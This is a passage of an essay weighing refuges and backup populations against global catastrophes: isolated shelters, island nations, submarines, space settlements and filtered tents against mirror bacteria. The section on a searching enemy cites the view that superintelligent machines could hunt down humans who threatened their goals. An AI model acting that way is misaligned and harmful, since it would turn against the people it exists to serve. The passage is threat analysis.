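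*f* might even be below 1 for the next civilisation. Arepo reports an informal suggestion by Luisa Rodriguez and Carl Shulman that survivors could benefit from the refined material left behind. If salvage halved the time they needed, their chance would be 79 per cent, almost the same as the present civilisation's. Arepo replies that much of the metal would corrode within perhaps 500 years, and that a one-time benefit can't offset disadvantages that grow with every collapse. This is a good reply for a long dark age or a series of collapses, but a weaker one for a single collapse followed by a quick recovery, although even then the survivors would have less coal and oil within easy reach.

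The model also keeps the yearly risk constant however slowly a civilisation develops. But a society short of fuel and metal might also build dangerous weapons more slowly. If a friction of 4 also cut the yearly risk to a quarter, the chance would return to 63 per cent, the same as without depletion. The two effects probably wouldn't cancel fully, because some dangers, such as engineered diseases, may not need much fuel or metal. Still, the bleakest figures depend on both high friction and undiminished risk, and Arepo has no direct evidence for that combination.

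Depletion is therefore a plausible reason to care about catastrophes that fall short of extinction, though its effect has not yet been measured. Arepo suggests conserving resources that several civilisations could reuse. If Arepo is right about corrosion, the speed of recovery also matters, because survivors who began rebuilding within a century could salvage far more metal than people who left a refuge after a thousand years.

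## Deciding whether to build a backup population in advance

Survivors can rebuild only if enough of them are in one place. A refuge would make that more likely, but it could cost billions and people would probably never need it. Supporters point to how much humanity would lose if the last survivors died. Critics reply that a refuge would rarely prevent that.

### The argument for a refuge

A refuge takes years to dig, stock and staff, so one meant for a sudden threat has to exist beforehand. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) recommends an occupied refuge, because it works even if nobody can predict when the catastrophe will come.

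Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy*, extends this to threats that nobody has thought of, and so can't set up an alarm for. Complicated machines also fail in unforeseen ways, so engineers add independent barriers, each of which should be enough by itself. A ship carries lifeboats even though its owner doesn't know what might sink it, and Jebari thinks a sealed refuge could do the same for humanity.

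A small group could be enough for humanity to recover. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, notes that groups of about seventy people seem to have colonised Polynesia and the Americas. He assumes that humanity survives if 100 people remain close to one another, and he expects them to return to today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. That may be a little fast, since farming populations doubled about every thousand years and 100 people need about 26 doublings to become 8 billion. The 100-person threshold is also uncertain, since Hanson mentions estimates that a species like ours needs ten thousand members.

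Finally, a backup population would preserve the possibility of future human lives. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, argues that preventing even a very unlikely extinction could have a high expected value, because all those lives depend on it. In *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Matheny quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that about 500 trillion people are still to come if the population stays constant, people live for about 100 years and humanity lasts ten million years.

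Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a refuge costs $20 billion and has a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity. By Sagan's count of future people, it saves 500 million lives on average, at $40 each. If only the 150 people inside matter, it saves 0.00015 lives on average, at about $130 trillion each. The case for a refuge therefore depends almost entirely on valuing future people. Jebari argues that few people think only those alive today matter, and that anyone who is unsure should give future generations some weight.

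The same calculation would favour anything else that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million for $20 billion, including better prevention. The one-in-a-million figure is also an assumption, and most of the dispute is about it.

### When a hundred extra survivors would matter

Hanson offers a reason to think that a small group could make the difference. For many kinds of disaster, the chance that an event is more severe than some level *s* roughly follows a power law:

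chance = *k* × *s*^(−*α*)

For deaths in wars, *α* is about 0.41, so a war that kills at least ten times as many people is about 39 per cent as likely (10^(−0.41) = 0.39). Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds nearly four times as many expected deaths as the step below it (10 × 0.39 = 3.9). If the pattern continues to the largest possible wars, most of the expected deaths come from wars that kill a large part of humanity.

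The outcome beyond that point depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive. If they differ little, a disaster slightly worse than one that leaves many millions alive would kill everyone, and only prevention would help. If they differ a lot, because some live far away or have years of food, a disaster could leave a few dozen or a few hundred people alive. A refuge might then move humanity from just below the threshold to just above it.

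People differ a lot in where they live and what they have stored, which supports Hanson's second case. The power law is weaker evidence, because nobody has data on wars that killed most of humanity, and Hanson uses the law only as a reference case. The law must fail for some disasters. Earthquakes, for example, are limited in size because rock breaks under enough pressure.

### Too small, too large, or already covered

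Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, makes that point about earthquakes as part of a wider critique. He describes a refuge as a bet on three conditions:

- A global catastrophe happens.
- The people in the refuge survive it.
- They can then help civilisation recover in a way that people outside could not manage without them.

Many catastrophes fail one of the last two conditions. Beckstead calls them "overkill" if people in the refuge would die too, and "underkill" if enough people, skills and resources would remain without the refuge. Very few catastrophes would leave the people in a refuge as the only survivors. In most of the others, the refuge's residents and stores would be a tiny share of what was left.

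Some people are already well placed to survive a catastrophe. In 2014 the United States had 59 nuclear submarines, which typically carried more than 100 people and could stay underwater for more than 90 days. Switzerland has shelter places for its whole population. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live in isolation and know how to survive without modern technology.

These accidental backups have weaknesses. Ninety days underwater in a submarine, or the four and a half months of food in the Swiss shelters, would cover only a small part of a nuclear winter lasting ten years or more. Officials might not reach government bunkers before missiles arrived. Submarine crews may have too few women to found a population, and in 2014 the US Navy had not yet posted any women to attack submarines. Isolated peoples have the best chance of surviving, but Beckstead reports the economic historian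 Joel Mokyr's view that industrial civilisation needed an unusual scientific culture. If Mokyr is right, the survivors might never rebuild that civilisation, though Beckstead adds that people from a refuge might not either.

Beckstead's own later essay, *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015), weakens the objection about small catastrophes. He argues that a disaster killing hundreds of millions of people might permanently damage humanity's prospects even if it came nowhere near causing extinction. If such a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening, and civilisation then has a 2 per cent chance of never fully recovering, it threatens the long-term future as much as an extinction event with a 0.1 per cent chance of happening. A refuge that speeds up recovery could therefore be valuable even when millions of others survive.

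How it would do so is less clear. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, suggest that refuges could pass on culture and give scattered survivors a place to gather. Beckstead considers something similar the most promising use for them. A refuge may hold a small share of the world's food, tools and farmers, but they would be in one place, with people who already know how to cooperate. Planners could get much of that benefit by training and equipping existing remote communities, which would probably cost less than building a new refuge.

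The reply about unforeseen threats is harder to judge. Beckstead expects unknown threats to resemble the known ones, and a refuge would not help with most of those. Ćirković and colleagues point out that scientists had recognised the danger from supervolcanoes only in the previous 25 years, so the list of known threats is probably incomplete. But supervolcanoes threaten people mainly through failed harvests, as asteroids do, which fits Beckstead's expectation. One example can't show what the next threat will be like, and a refuge is one of the few measures that could help before anyone knows what the threat is.

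Beckstead also considers only one catastrophe at a time, because several independent ones are unlikely to coincide. But one catastrophe can weaken the defences against the next, so a refuge might matter after two events that would each be "underkill" on their own.

Beckstead argues persuasively against building a refuge as general insurance. His critique doesn't rule out a refuge against a few particular threats, or one that helps survivors cooperate. He conjectures that work on biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food would do more good, but doesn't compare the options in detail.

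### Which threats a refuge helps with

The table mostly follows Beckstead's sorting of the threats.

| Threat | What the survivors would face | What a refuge could add |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes and hurricanes | Local or regional damage | Almost nothing |
| Nuclear war, supereruption or large impact | Years of poor harvests | A protected food supply for a small group |
| Natural pandemic | Illness and perhaps social collapse | Little for survival, perhaps more for recovery |
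| Pandemic engineered to kill everyone | Infection in almost every community | Possibly the only uninfected people |
| Cobalt bombs | Decades of dangerous radiation | Survival, if it has decades of food |
| Gamma-ray burst, supernova or extreme climate change | Very long-lasting damage to the environment | Little, because people still need somewhere to live afterwards |
| Physics accident that destroys the Earth | Nothing left to return to | Nothing, if the refuge is on Earth |
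| Powerful hostile agent | A search for survivors | Very little |

Nuclear war would probably leave many people alive at first. Beckstead cites a 1979 US government study which estimated that an all-out war would kill 35 to 77 per cent of Americans and 20 to 40 per cent of Russians within 30 days. The greater danger to the species is the famine that may follow. If people share the remaining food equally, or fight over it, perhaps nobody gets enough to last until harvests recover. A secret, isolated refuge could protect enough food for a few hundred people, but so could a well-armed group in control of a grain store. Our ancestors also survived the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 74,000 years ago, though a much larger share of them could find their own food than of people today.

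An engineered pandemic is a better reason to build a refuge. Beckstead doubts that a disease could reach every isolated people unless someone spread it from aircraft or designed it to travel through animals or the environment. Ćirković and colleagues note that germs able to infect many species can reach even isolated individuals. In that case, a sealed refuge protects people better than distance does, because a remote village still has contact with birds and rodents. But the residents have to be inside before anyone detects the disease. Otherwise, Jebari warns, someone infected with a slow-acting microbe could carry it in.

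For less extreme diseases, governments may not need to build a refuge. Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) reports that the geographers Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams found that China and Western Australia were successful refuges for the first two years of COVID-19. China is neither remote nor small, so its success suggests that a whole society can sometimes be a refuge. But both places had to learn of the disease in time to keep it out, which they might not manage with a stealth pandemic.

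A cobalt bomb is a nuclear weapon with a cobalt casing that turns into radioactive cobalt-60 when the bomb explodes. Half of the cobalt-60 decays every 5.26 years, so the radiation takes about 53 years to fall to a thousandth of its starting level. Existing shelters generally hold no more than about a year's food, so the only survivors might be people in a refuge that could grow its own. However, there is no public record of anyone building such a bomb, and an early analysis gave reasons to doubt that it could spread the material evenly enough to kill everyone.

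Beckstead considers some dangers too long-lasting for a refuge, but people might survive some of these if they could live away from the Earth's surface. Baum and colleagues call complete isolation from the surface *surface-independence*, which a refuge could achieve underground, underwater or in space. If the surface never recovered, the residents would have to expand their underground or undersea refuge instead of repopulating the surface.

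### Why a searching enemy is the hardest case

Unlike an asteroid or a disease, an enemy can search for survivors. Beckstead quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought that existing bunkers and supplies would let enough people survive most catastrophes, but that superintelligent machines could seek out humans who threatened their goals.

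If an enemy has a 5 per cent chance of finding a hidden refuge each year, the refuge has a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden for two years, but only an 8 per cent chance for fifty. Two years might be long enough for an epidemic to end, but a hostile agent may never stop searching, and residents who come out to farm and build towns would be much easier to find. Even a perfectly hidden refuge could therefore fail as a backup, because its people would survive but be unable to rebuild.

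A refuge is also hard to keep secret. Builders and suppliers know where it is, and an underground refuge has to release heat that might reveal its location. A settlement in space isn't necessarily safe either, because an enemy that controls software or communications used both there and on Earth could attack both places at once.

Whether a secret refuge is worth building depends on how well the enemy can search for it. A small group that releases a disease may be unable to search the oceans and mountains afterwards, so a secret refuge could still work against it. If the enemy can search the whole planet for decades, money is much better spent on preventing the attack than on hiding from it.

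### What a backup is worth before it is finished

Even where a refuge would work, it protects nobody until it is ready. Turyshev gives a formula for this in the case of a settlement in space, and it applies to any backup population. If the backup already works, it lowers the chance of extinction by

benefit = *p* × *q*

where *p* is the chance of an event that kills everyone outside it, and *q* is the chance that the people in the backup then carry on. If it is still under construction, *q* changes over time, and the benefit over a period of *T* years is

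benefit = ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) × *q*(*t*) d*t*

Here *f*(*t*) is the chance per year that the event happens at time *t*. For each year, the formula multiplies the chance of the event by the chance that the backup would work, then adds up the results.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of such an event, spread evenly over 100 years. The backup takes 30 years to build, and then has a 90 per cent chance of carrying humanity through. It works in 70 of the 100 years, so

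benefit = 1% × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 percentage points

A calculation that ignored the construction time would give 0.90 points. Turyshev offers these as illustrative figures, not estimates of any real risk. The same method gives the benefit for other lead times and chances of survival:

| Time to build | Benefit at 90% survival | Benefit at 60% survival |
|---|---|---|
| Ready now | 0.90 points | 0.60 points |
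| 10 years | 0.81 points | 0.54 points |
| 30 years | 0.63 points | 0.42 points |
| 60 years | 0.36 points | 0.24 points |

A refuge with only a 70 per cent chance of survival would also be worth 0.63 points if builders could finish it in ten years. Planners might therefore do as well with a simpler refuge on Earth as with a much better one that takes twenty years longer.

If half of the 1 per cent risk falls in the first 30 years, the benefit of the slower project drops to 0.45 points. Someone who expects the most dangerous period to come soon therefore has good reason to prefer whichever project can be ready first.

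### Comparing a backup with protection on Earth

A backup has to compete with other ways of spending the money. Turyshev compares it with an alternative that prevents the loss, or protects people on Earth, in a share *e* of cases. The backup is the better choice if

*V* × *p* × (*q* − *e*) + extra side benefits > extra cost

*V* is the value of avoiding the loss, and the side benefits include things like scientific discoveries. If both options have the same side benefits, the event has to be at least this likely:

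*p* > (extra cost ÷ *V*) ÷ (*q* − *e*)

Suppose the backup costs more than the alternative by one-thousandth of the value at stake, and the alternative works half the time. If the backup has a 90 per cent chance of survival, it is better only when the probability of the event is above 0.25 per cent (0.001 ÷ 0.4). If the backup's chance of survival is 60 per cent, the threshold rises to 1 per cent (0.001 ÷ 0.1). If the backup works no more often than the alternative, safety can't justify paying more for it.

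Those thresholds assume that the backup is ready at once. With the 30-year lead time from the previous example, the backup with a 90 per cent chance of survival averages 63 per cent over the century. If the alternative is ready now, the threshold becomes about 0.77 per cent (0.001 ÷ 0.13). The backup with a 60 per cent chance of survival averages 42 per cent, less than the alternative's 50 per cent, so no probability is high enough to justify it.

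Matheny's argument about future lives affects only part of this result. If *V* is $1,000 trillion, or $2 for each of Sagan's 500 trillion future people, an extra cost of $1 trillion is one-thousandth of the value at stake. Anyone who values those lives more highly will accept a backup against a less likely event. But a larger *V* raises the value of both options, so it can't justify a backup that works less often than the alternative.

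Planners may also be able to afford both. If they already have the alternative, a backup adds value only when the alternative fails, so its extra benefit is *p* × (1 − *e*) × *q*. At a full cost of one-thousandth of *V*, with no construction delay, the threshold is about 0.22 per cent at 90 per cent survival and 0.33 per cent at 60 per cent. A mediocre backup therefore looks much better as an addition than as a replacement. This assumes that the backup works equally well when the alternative fails, which planners would have to check for each threat.

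Cost estimates are too rough to rank the options in general. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016) estimates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01 per cent would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year, a more than 3,000-fold range. Planners will probably learn more by comparing two options against one threat than by looking for a standard cost of reducing extinction risk.

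### A settlement on the Moon or Mars

A settlement in space could survive disasters that left nowhere safe on Earth. It also takes longer to establish than any other backup, and it will need support from Earth for most of that time. Turyshev distinguishes permanent residence, which can rely on trade with Earth, from independence. An independent population has to raise healthy children through several generations and replace everything it needs, including the machines that make other machines.

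Health research is the part that money can speed up least. Nobody knows whether people could complete pregnancies and grow up healthy in low gravity. Gravity on the Moon is about 17 per cent of the Earth's, and on Mars 38 per cent. In one set of experiments on mice, certain measures of muscle were preserved only at 67 per cent of the Earth's gravity or above. This is a reason not to assume that Martian gravity is enough for humans, though it doesn't establish a human limit. Researchers would have to follow children into adulthood and then study the next generation, which would take decades even if every result were good.

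A rotating habitat could provide more gravity. Matching the Earth's at two turns a minute would require a radius of 224 metres, though builders could join smaller modules across that distance instead of building one large vessel. Settlers would also need protection from radiation. To meet one chosen limit on radiation from deep space, a Martian settlement would need about 63,000 tonnes of cover per hectare, so settlers would have to use local soil or rock.

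Building up industry also takes a long time. In Turyshev's example, a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1 per cent a year needs about 1.8 tonnes of new and replacement equipment per person each year. Making this equipment locally would raise average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. If ships and local factories supply 3,000 tonnes a year, the settlement takes about 13 years to build up its stock. At 1,000 tonnes a year it never does, because equipment wears out too quickly.

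Partial independence may not keep a settlement alive once deliveries stop. In one example, a local production plant cuts ten years of deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419, but the settlement could still fail soon after the last ship if the missing cargo included one essential medicine or electronic part. Astronauts have made tools with 3D printers in space, but nobody has shown that a settlement could make all its own seals, electronics, drugs and chemical catalysts.

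Turyshev considers recoverable habitats, resource pilots and controlled-gravity studies credible within 10 to 20 years if funding is sustained. Broad industrial independence would take decades more. There is no date for a population that can survive without Earth, because some of the biological questions may have unfavourable answers. In the benefit formula, *q* therefore stays close to zero for a long time, even if people are already living on Mars.

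The cost is also high. Jebari scaled an estimate for a four-person Moon base up to 80 people and got about $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year, not including the cost of making it self-sufficient. The method is crude, since a larger base might cost less per person, and Jebari thought the original estimate too optimistic. Ćirković and colleagues also expect refuges on Earth to be cheaper, although they note that spreading over a wider area generally helps a species survive.

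Space programs with other goals could cover much of the cost of a backup population. Baum and colleagues suggest adding refuges to missions that governments or companies would fly anyway for science, politics or commerce. In *Security Among The Stars*, Chris expects curiosity, pride, profit and national competition to drive settlement, and recommends influencing it early so that it also makes humanity safer. This approach is sensible if it adds little to the cost of existing plans. Cheap transport may make it harder because, as Turyshev points out, it helps people live in space but gives them less reason to make things for themselves. Someone would still have to pay for factories that a settlement would need only if supply ships stopped coming.

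### New dangers and weaker prevention

Both formulas leave out the possibility that building a backup makes a catastrophe more likely. Technology that lets a settlement move large bodies through space could also direct one at the Earth. A settlement and its home country might go to war. Leaders with places in a refuge might take more risks, or spend less on preventing disasters. Turyshev says planners must subtract any such increase in risk, but does not estimate its size.

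The effect on extinction risk is easy to calculate if the new danger leaves the backup unharmed. Let *p* be the chance of the catastrophe without the backup and *p′* the chance with it. The backup lowers the total risk of extinction only if

*p′* × (1 − *q*) < *p*

In the earlier example, the backup works in 63 per cent of cases on average, so the chance of catastrophe on Earth could rise from 1 per cent to about 2.7 per cent before extinction became more likely than without the backup. Among 8 billion people, that rise would mean about 136 million more deaths on average. A planner who looked only at the survival of the species could therefore approve a project that was disastrous for people on Earth.

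A weaker backup can offset only a much smaller increase in risk. If it works in 5 per cent of cases, a rise in the chance of catastrophe from 1 per cent to just over 1.05 per cent cancels its benefit. Supporters of a modest refuge should therefore worry most about careless prevention, because a small change in other people's behaviour could cancel the refuge's benefit.

Dangers that also reach the backup are worse. If the space settlement raises the chance of a war that kills both populations by 0.63 percentage points, that cancels its entire benefit. A refuge on Earth avoids most of the military dangers of space travel, though it could still encourage recklessness.

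There is no good evidence on whether leaders would take more risks because a refuge existed. Having insurance doesn't usually lead people to burn down their houses, and a place underground is a poor substitute for a working country. But the danger is greatest if the people who decide about war and weapons can count on a place themselves. Jebari would choose most residents at random, as courts choose juries, so that these people couldn't count on one.

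## Choosing between inhabited refuges and shelters entered after an alarm

A backup population can live in its refuge all the time or move in after an alarm. Moving in later is far cheaper, because people keep their jobs and homes until something goes wrong. But they have to notice the danger in time and get inside without bringing it with them. Bringing it in is mainly a risk with disease, because one infected person could kill everyone inside. Survivors of a nuclear war can't bring nuclear winter in with them, so they may still be able to enter a shelter weeks after the war.

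### The chance of letting the disease in

If a share *p* of the population is infected when the doors close, and *n* people chosen at random are inside, then

chance that nobody inside is infected = (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share infected when the doors close | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |

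Delay makes it much more likely that someone will bring the infection into the shelter. If infections double every three days, the infected share of the population rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent during ten days of argument, and the chance that a group of 100 has no infected members falls from 90 to 37 per cent. The sequencing system that Patel and colleagues designed would raise the alarm at about 1 per cent, so a group of 100 that relied on it would have a 37 per cent chance even if it entered the shelter immediately. In the very fast epidemic they modelled, another four days of travel would cut that chance to 0.3 per cent.

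One remedy is to split people up before they enter. If 1,000 people go into ten sealed groups of 100 when 1 per cent of the population is infected, about four groups should be free of infection, and there is only about a 1 per cent chance that all ten have a case. This works only if the groups do not share air, food or staff.

Screening also helps. A test that catches nine in ten infections does about as much good as a tenfold drop in the share of people infected, but a new disease may have no test at first. Quarantine can also identify infected people if it lasts longer than the infection stays hidden and people wait in separate rooms. Two weeks would not reveal a disease that stays hidden for a year, and in a shared dormitory one case could become twenty.

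### Islands where people already live

An inhabited island becomes a refuge when its government closes the border. Quarantine kept New Caledonia and American Samoa free of deaths from the 1918 influenza, according to *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*. Wilson (2017) adds that closure sometimes protected military bases too, and that SARS spread slowly enough to leave time for closing borders.

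Air travel has left countries less time to close their borders. Before COVID-19, roughly 20,000 people a day arrived in New Zealand. If one traveller in 100,000 is infected, the chance that at least one infected person arrives is 18 per cent in a day and 75 per cent in a week. A country with this many arrivals therefore has to close its border within days of the first reports, or be able to stop the outbreaks that infected travellers start.

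Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, ranked 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. They scored each on nine measures of resilience covering its location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand, then Iceland. The ranking is a first demonstration, and weighting the measures differently could change the order. They did not settle how quickly each country could close its border, whether a large island within a country, such as Tasmania, would be a better choice, or what residents would think of their home serving as a refuge.

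A later ranking by the same researchers used 14 factors, including education, military capability and health security. Newswise reports that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Japan and Cuba ranked highest, and that the researchers linked the islands' early COVID-19 results to their low visitor numbers and distance from the nearest landmass.

*Islands as refuges* recommends much smaller places, with 100 to 1,000 people, thousands of kilometres from any large settlement and preferably out of reach of aircraft. The recommendations differ because the refuges have different purposes. A few hundred people on a remote island are easier to isolate, but they can't make medicines or machine parts. According to Global & Disaster Medicine, Boyd and Wilson sought places from which people could rebuild a large technological society, which takes a much larger population.

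Migrating birds can bring disease even to a remote island, and so can ships with infected passengers, which may wander the oceans for months. An asteroid or a landslide can cause a huge wave, so *Islands as refuges* suggests building the refuge more than about 100 metres above the sea.

Islands may also help when something blocks the sunlight, because the surrounding ocean cools slowly. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes*, suggest that some island nations in the Southern Hemisphere could survive and help to restart civilisation elsewhere. They warn that these islands would have to withstand the catastrophe's other effects as well as secure enough food. New Zealand, for instance, closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so its farmers could lack the diesel to harvest their grain.

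For an island, the costs are therefore mostly the travel and trade lost during a closure and the fuel and parts stockpiled beforehand. The University of Otago suggests that New Zealand could plan jointly with Australia. Boyd and Wilson, in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, propose rewording the Sendai framework, the UN's agreement on reducing disaster risk, to require measures against global catastrophes.

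### How China and Western Australia kept COVID-19 out

*Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) distinguishes *closed* refuges, which allow no contact with the outside, from *open* ones, which allow some and contain any outbreaks that result. China and Western Australia, the two COVID-19 refuges mentioned earlier, were both open refuges, and neither is an island. The table gives the official totals the paper reports for 18 January 2022.

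| Place | Cases per 100,000 people | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | 0.4 |
| Western Australia | 49 | 0.3 |
| New Zealand | 307 | 1.1 |
| Australia as a whole | 5,590 | 11 |
| Iceland | 13,724 | 12 |
| Japan | 1,505 | 15 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 7,217 | 228 |
| United States | 19,553 | 255 |

Official figures miss many cases. One model estimated that China had nearly 150 times as many infections as it officially counted. Even so, the model's estimate of infections per person in China was only about one-seventieth of its estimate for the United States.

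China tested people on a huge scale, confined infected people and sometimes whole regions, and quarantined international arrivals. After two undocumented migrants brought the virus across the border from Myanmar, officials tested more than 280,000 local people. They also tested animals and destroyed infected ones. Western Australia had only a few cases early in the pandemic. At first it followed the same rules as the rest of the country, but it kept its border controls when other states relaxed theirs in December 2021.

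The two places have little in common politically, but according to the Society for Risk Analysis they shared centralised government, the capacity to isolate themselves, social cohesion and a strong wish to keep the virus out. Both also kept trading on a large scale, which helps the rest of the world and which a sealed bunker can't do. But this meant that neither place had to live without outside goods. A pandemic that stopped factories and ports elsewhere would have been a harder test.

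Being an island did not guarantee a low death rate either. Boyd and Wilson's later work rated Trinidad and Tobago among the top ten islands, yet the country's death rate was close to that of the United States. Iceland and Australia had many cases but few deaths, probably because their isolation delayed most infections until after people had been vaccinated.

None of these refuges was permanent. Western Australia relaxed its border in March 2022. China dropped most of its controls that December, and the virus probably infected most of the population within weeks. Critics had called the Chinese restrictions draconian, and a democracy might not have been able to keep them up for three years. COVID-19 killed only a small share of the people it infected. Fear of a deadlier disease might make people more willing to obey such rules, but it could also keep vital workers at home.

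### Living in the refuge all the time

Jebari wants people living underground before any alarm, so that nobody can bring in a slow-acting microbe at the last minute. His refuge would hold about 150 people, roughly the number with whom one person can keep up stable relationships. Most would be aged 18 to 40 and serve for about a year, alongside a small permanent staff of engineers, doctors, psychologists and growers. New residents would spend at least a few weeks in quarantine before entering. The refuge would have provisions for several decades, a small nuclear reactor, fish tanks and crops grown in water. Jebari compares its cost with that of an Ohio-class submarine, which carries about the same number of people and costs $2 billion, but he accepts that the refuge could cost ten times as much.

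Living there continuously helps because residents enter when the disease is rarer. Take 150 randomly chosen residents who all change over on the same day, and an alarm that comes when 1 per cent of people outside are infected. Leaving aside any benefit from quarantine, the chance that nobody inside is infected would be:

| Time since the residents entered | Infections double every 10 days | Infections double every 30 days |
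|---|---|---|
| They enter at the alarm | 22% | 22% |
| 30 days | 83% | 47% |
| 90 days | 99.7% | 83% |
| 180 days | Nearly 100% | 98% |

With a yearly changeover and an alarm on a random day, the average chance is about 96 per cent for the faster disease and 87 per cent for the slower one, both well above 22 per cent.

An inhabited refuge still depends on an alarm, which is easy to miss in Jebari's argument. In a stealth pandemic, a yearly rotation could replace everyone in the refuge before the first illnesses raised the alarm, and a few weeks of quarantine would not reveal the newcomers' infection. Using two refuges could avoid this if residents stayed for two years and the changeovers were a year apart, because one group would then always have been inside for at least a year.

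Another advantage of an occupied refuge is that living in it tests it. Residents will discover a broken pump or a bad kitchen rota in an ordinary year, before a catastrophe. In Biosphere 2, an experiment in which a small crew lived in a sealed dome, people ran short of food and oxygen, suffered from depression and split into factions. Jebari would rather find such problems while the residents can still go home.

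Two of his proposals conflict. He wants the refuge's location to be a state secret, but he also wants to draft ordinary people at random to live there. After 20 years of yearly rotation, about 3,000 former residents would know where it was. Even in a pandemic, that could lead desperate people to come to the refuge.

### Submarines

Some submarines would already be at sea when a catastrophe started. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, Turchin and Green (2017) guess that 35 to 70 of the world's nuclear submarines are on patrol at any time. Their crews make oxygen and fresh water from the sea, and their reactors can run for many years. Seawater dilutes fallout, carries away the reactor's heat and stays cool even if the surface briefly becomes too hot for people.

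A crew that left port before the alarm is in much the same position as the residents of an occupied refuge. If patrols last three months, the average crew has been away for about 45 days. If 1 per cent of people on land are infected and infections have doubled every ten days, a crew of 155 that left 45 days ago has a 93 per cent chance of being free of the disease. The navy has until the crew's food runs out to tell them not to come home.

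Food is the tightest limit. Turchin and Green calculate how long an Ohio-class submarine could stay at sea if supplies replaced its missiles. The 24 missiles weigh 1,416 tonnes in total, and they allow 5 kilograms of supplies per person per day:

1,416,000 ÷ (155 × 5) ≈ 1,827 days, or five years

That calculation covers only the weight of the supplies, not whether they would fit. The hull and machinery also wear out, and Turchin and Green think a submarine could last at most about five years without an overhaul in port. Their comparison of designs gives a rebuilt submarine only six months of independence from the surface, so five years looks like an upper limit rather than the expected duration.

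| Option | People | Time independent of the surface | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military submarines as they are | About 1,000 in all | 3–4 months | Nothing extra |
| The same, with more women, seeds, books and tools aboard | About 1,000 in all | 4 months | $1–100 million |
| One old submarine rebuilt as a refuge | 100–300 | 6 months | About $1 billion |
| One new submarine designed as a refuge | 200–500 | Two years or more | $2 billion |

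Turchin and Green call these costs preliminary. They favour small changes to existing submarines, because a large new project could take 10 to 30 years and be out of date when finished. That is sensible, but navies would have to agree. In a nuclear war, a missile submarine's crew has other orders, and an enemy may be hunting the submarine.

Turchin and Green estimate, without a calculation, that submarines would have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of saving humanity in a given catastrophe. Submarines would be little use against contamination that lasted for decades. The crew also could not rebuild anything until they landed, so the paper suggests preparing a remote island with a dock, stores and fertile ground. Turchin and Green would paint a civilian refuge submarine yellow to show that it was peaceful. The crew could turn off its identifying signal when they needed to hide.

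### Standby shelters against mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. *Mirror bacteria* would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but biologists fear that immune systems might not recognise them and that the microbes and viruses that normally limit bacteria could not control them. Mirror bacteria might then spread through soil, water and air, so avoiding infected people would not be enough protection.

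Ulrik Horn, who has started a company to make shelters against such bacteria, proposes an inflatable plastic tent with two rooms and an airlock. Fans push air in through several filters in a row, which keeps the pressure higher inside than outside, so air leaks out through any small hole instead of in. Strong gusts could overcome that pressure, so the tent stands inside a garage, barn or warehouse. Horn thinks most effort should go into preventing the bacteria from existing, and presents shelters as a last resort.

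The filters have to be extraordinarily good, because Horn assumes that a single microbe could kill everyone inside. Four people need at most about 100,000 cubic metres of air a year. He takes the highest count of microbes recorded in dust storms, 10 million per cubic metre, and assumes that it lasts all year:

100,000 × 10,000,000 = 10¹² microbes a year

To keep the chance that even one gets through to 1 per cent, the filters must let through no more than one in 10¹⁴. Engineers call this a 14-log reduction, where each "log" cuts the number tenfold.

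Standard high-grade filters stop 99.95 per cent of particles, so five in a row would in theory exceed the target. But the particles that get through one filter may also be the hardest for the next to stop. Tests at Los Alamos on filters in series, built to contain plutonium dust, found a 12-log reduction on average and 10-log at worst. At Horn's assumed concentration, 12-log would let in about one microbe a year and 10-log about a hundred. His case therefore relies on filters performing better than they did in those tests, though outdoor air would probably not be as dirty as a dust storm all year.

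#### The $10,000 claim

Horn estimates that materials could cost less than $10,000 per person per year of protection. His list adds up as follows:

| Item | Cost for one shelter |
|---|---|
| Filters and ducts | $3,900 |
| Tent | $10,300 |
| Water treatment, without a well | $4,000 |
| Waste system | $2,000 |
| Solar power and batteries in a sunny place | $12,000 |
| A year's food for six | $7,200 |
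| One protective suit | $2,000 |
| Decontamination equipment | $5,000 |
| Total | $46,400, or $7,733 each |

The total is for six people in a tent, but the company's first version allows only four. With four people, it comes to $11,000 each. The list also leaves out labour, the building around the tent and spare equipment, and includes only one suit. But most of the equipment would last longer than a year, so a second year might cost little more than food, fresh filters and repairs. The first commercial version, which has no food or power supply, should sell for about $39,000.

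Even the higher figures are far below the cost of Jebari's refuge, which would be about $13 million per place at submarine prices. But Jebari's refuge would be designed to last for decades, while Horn's budget covers one year of food.

#### Leaks, water and food

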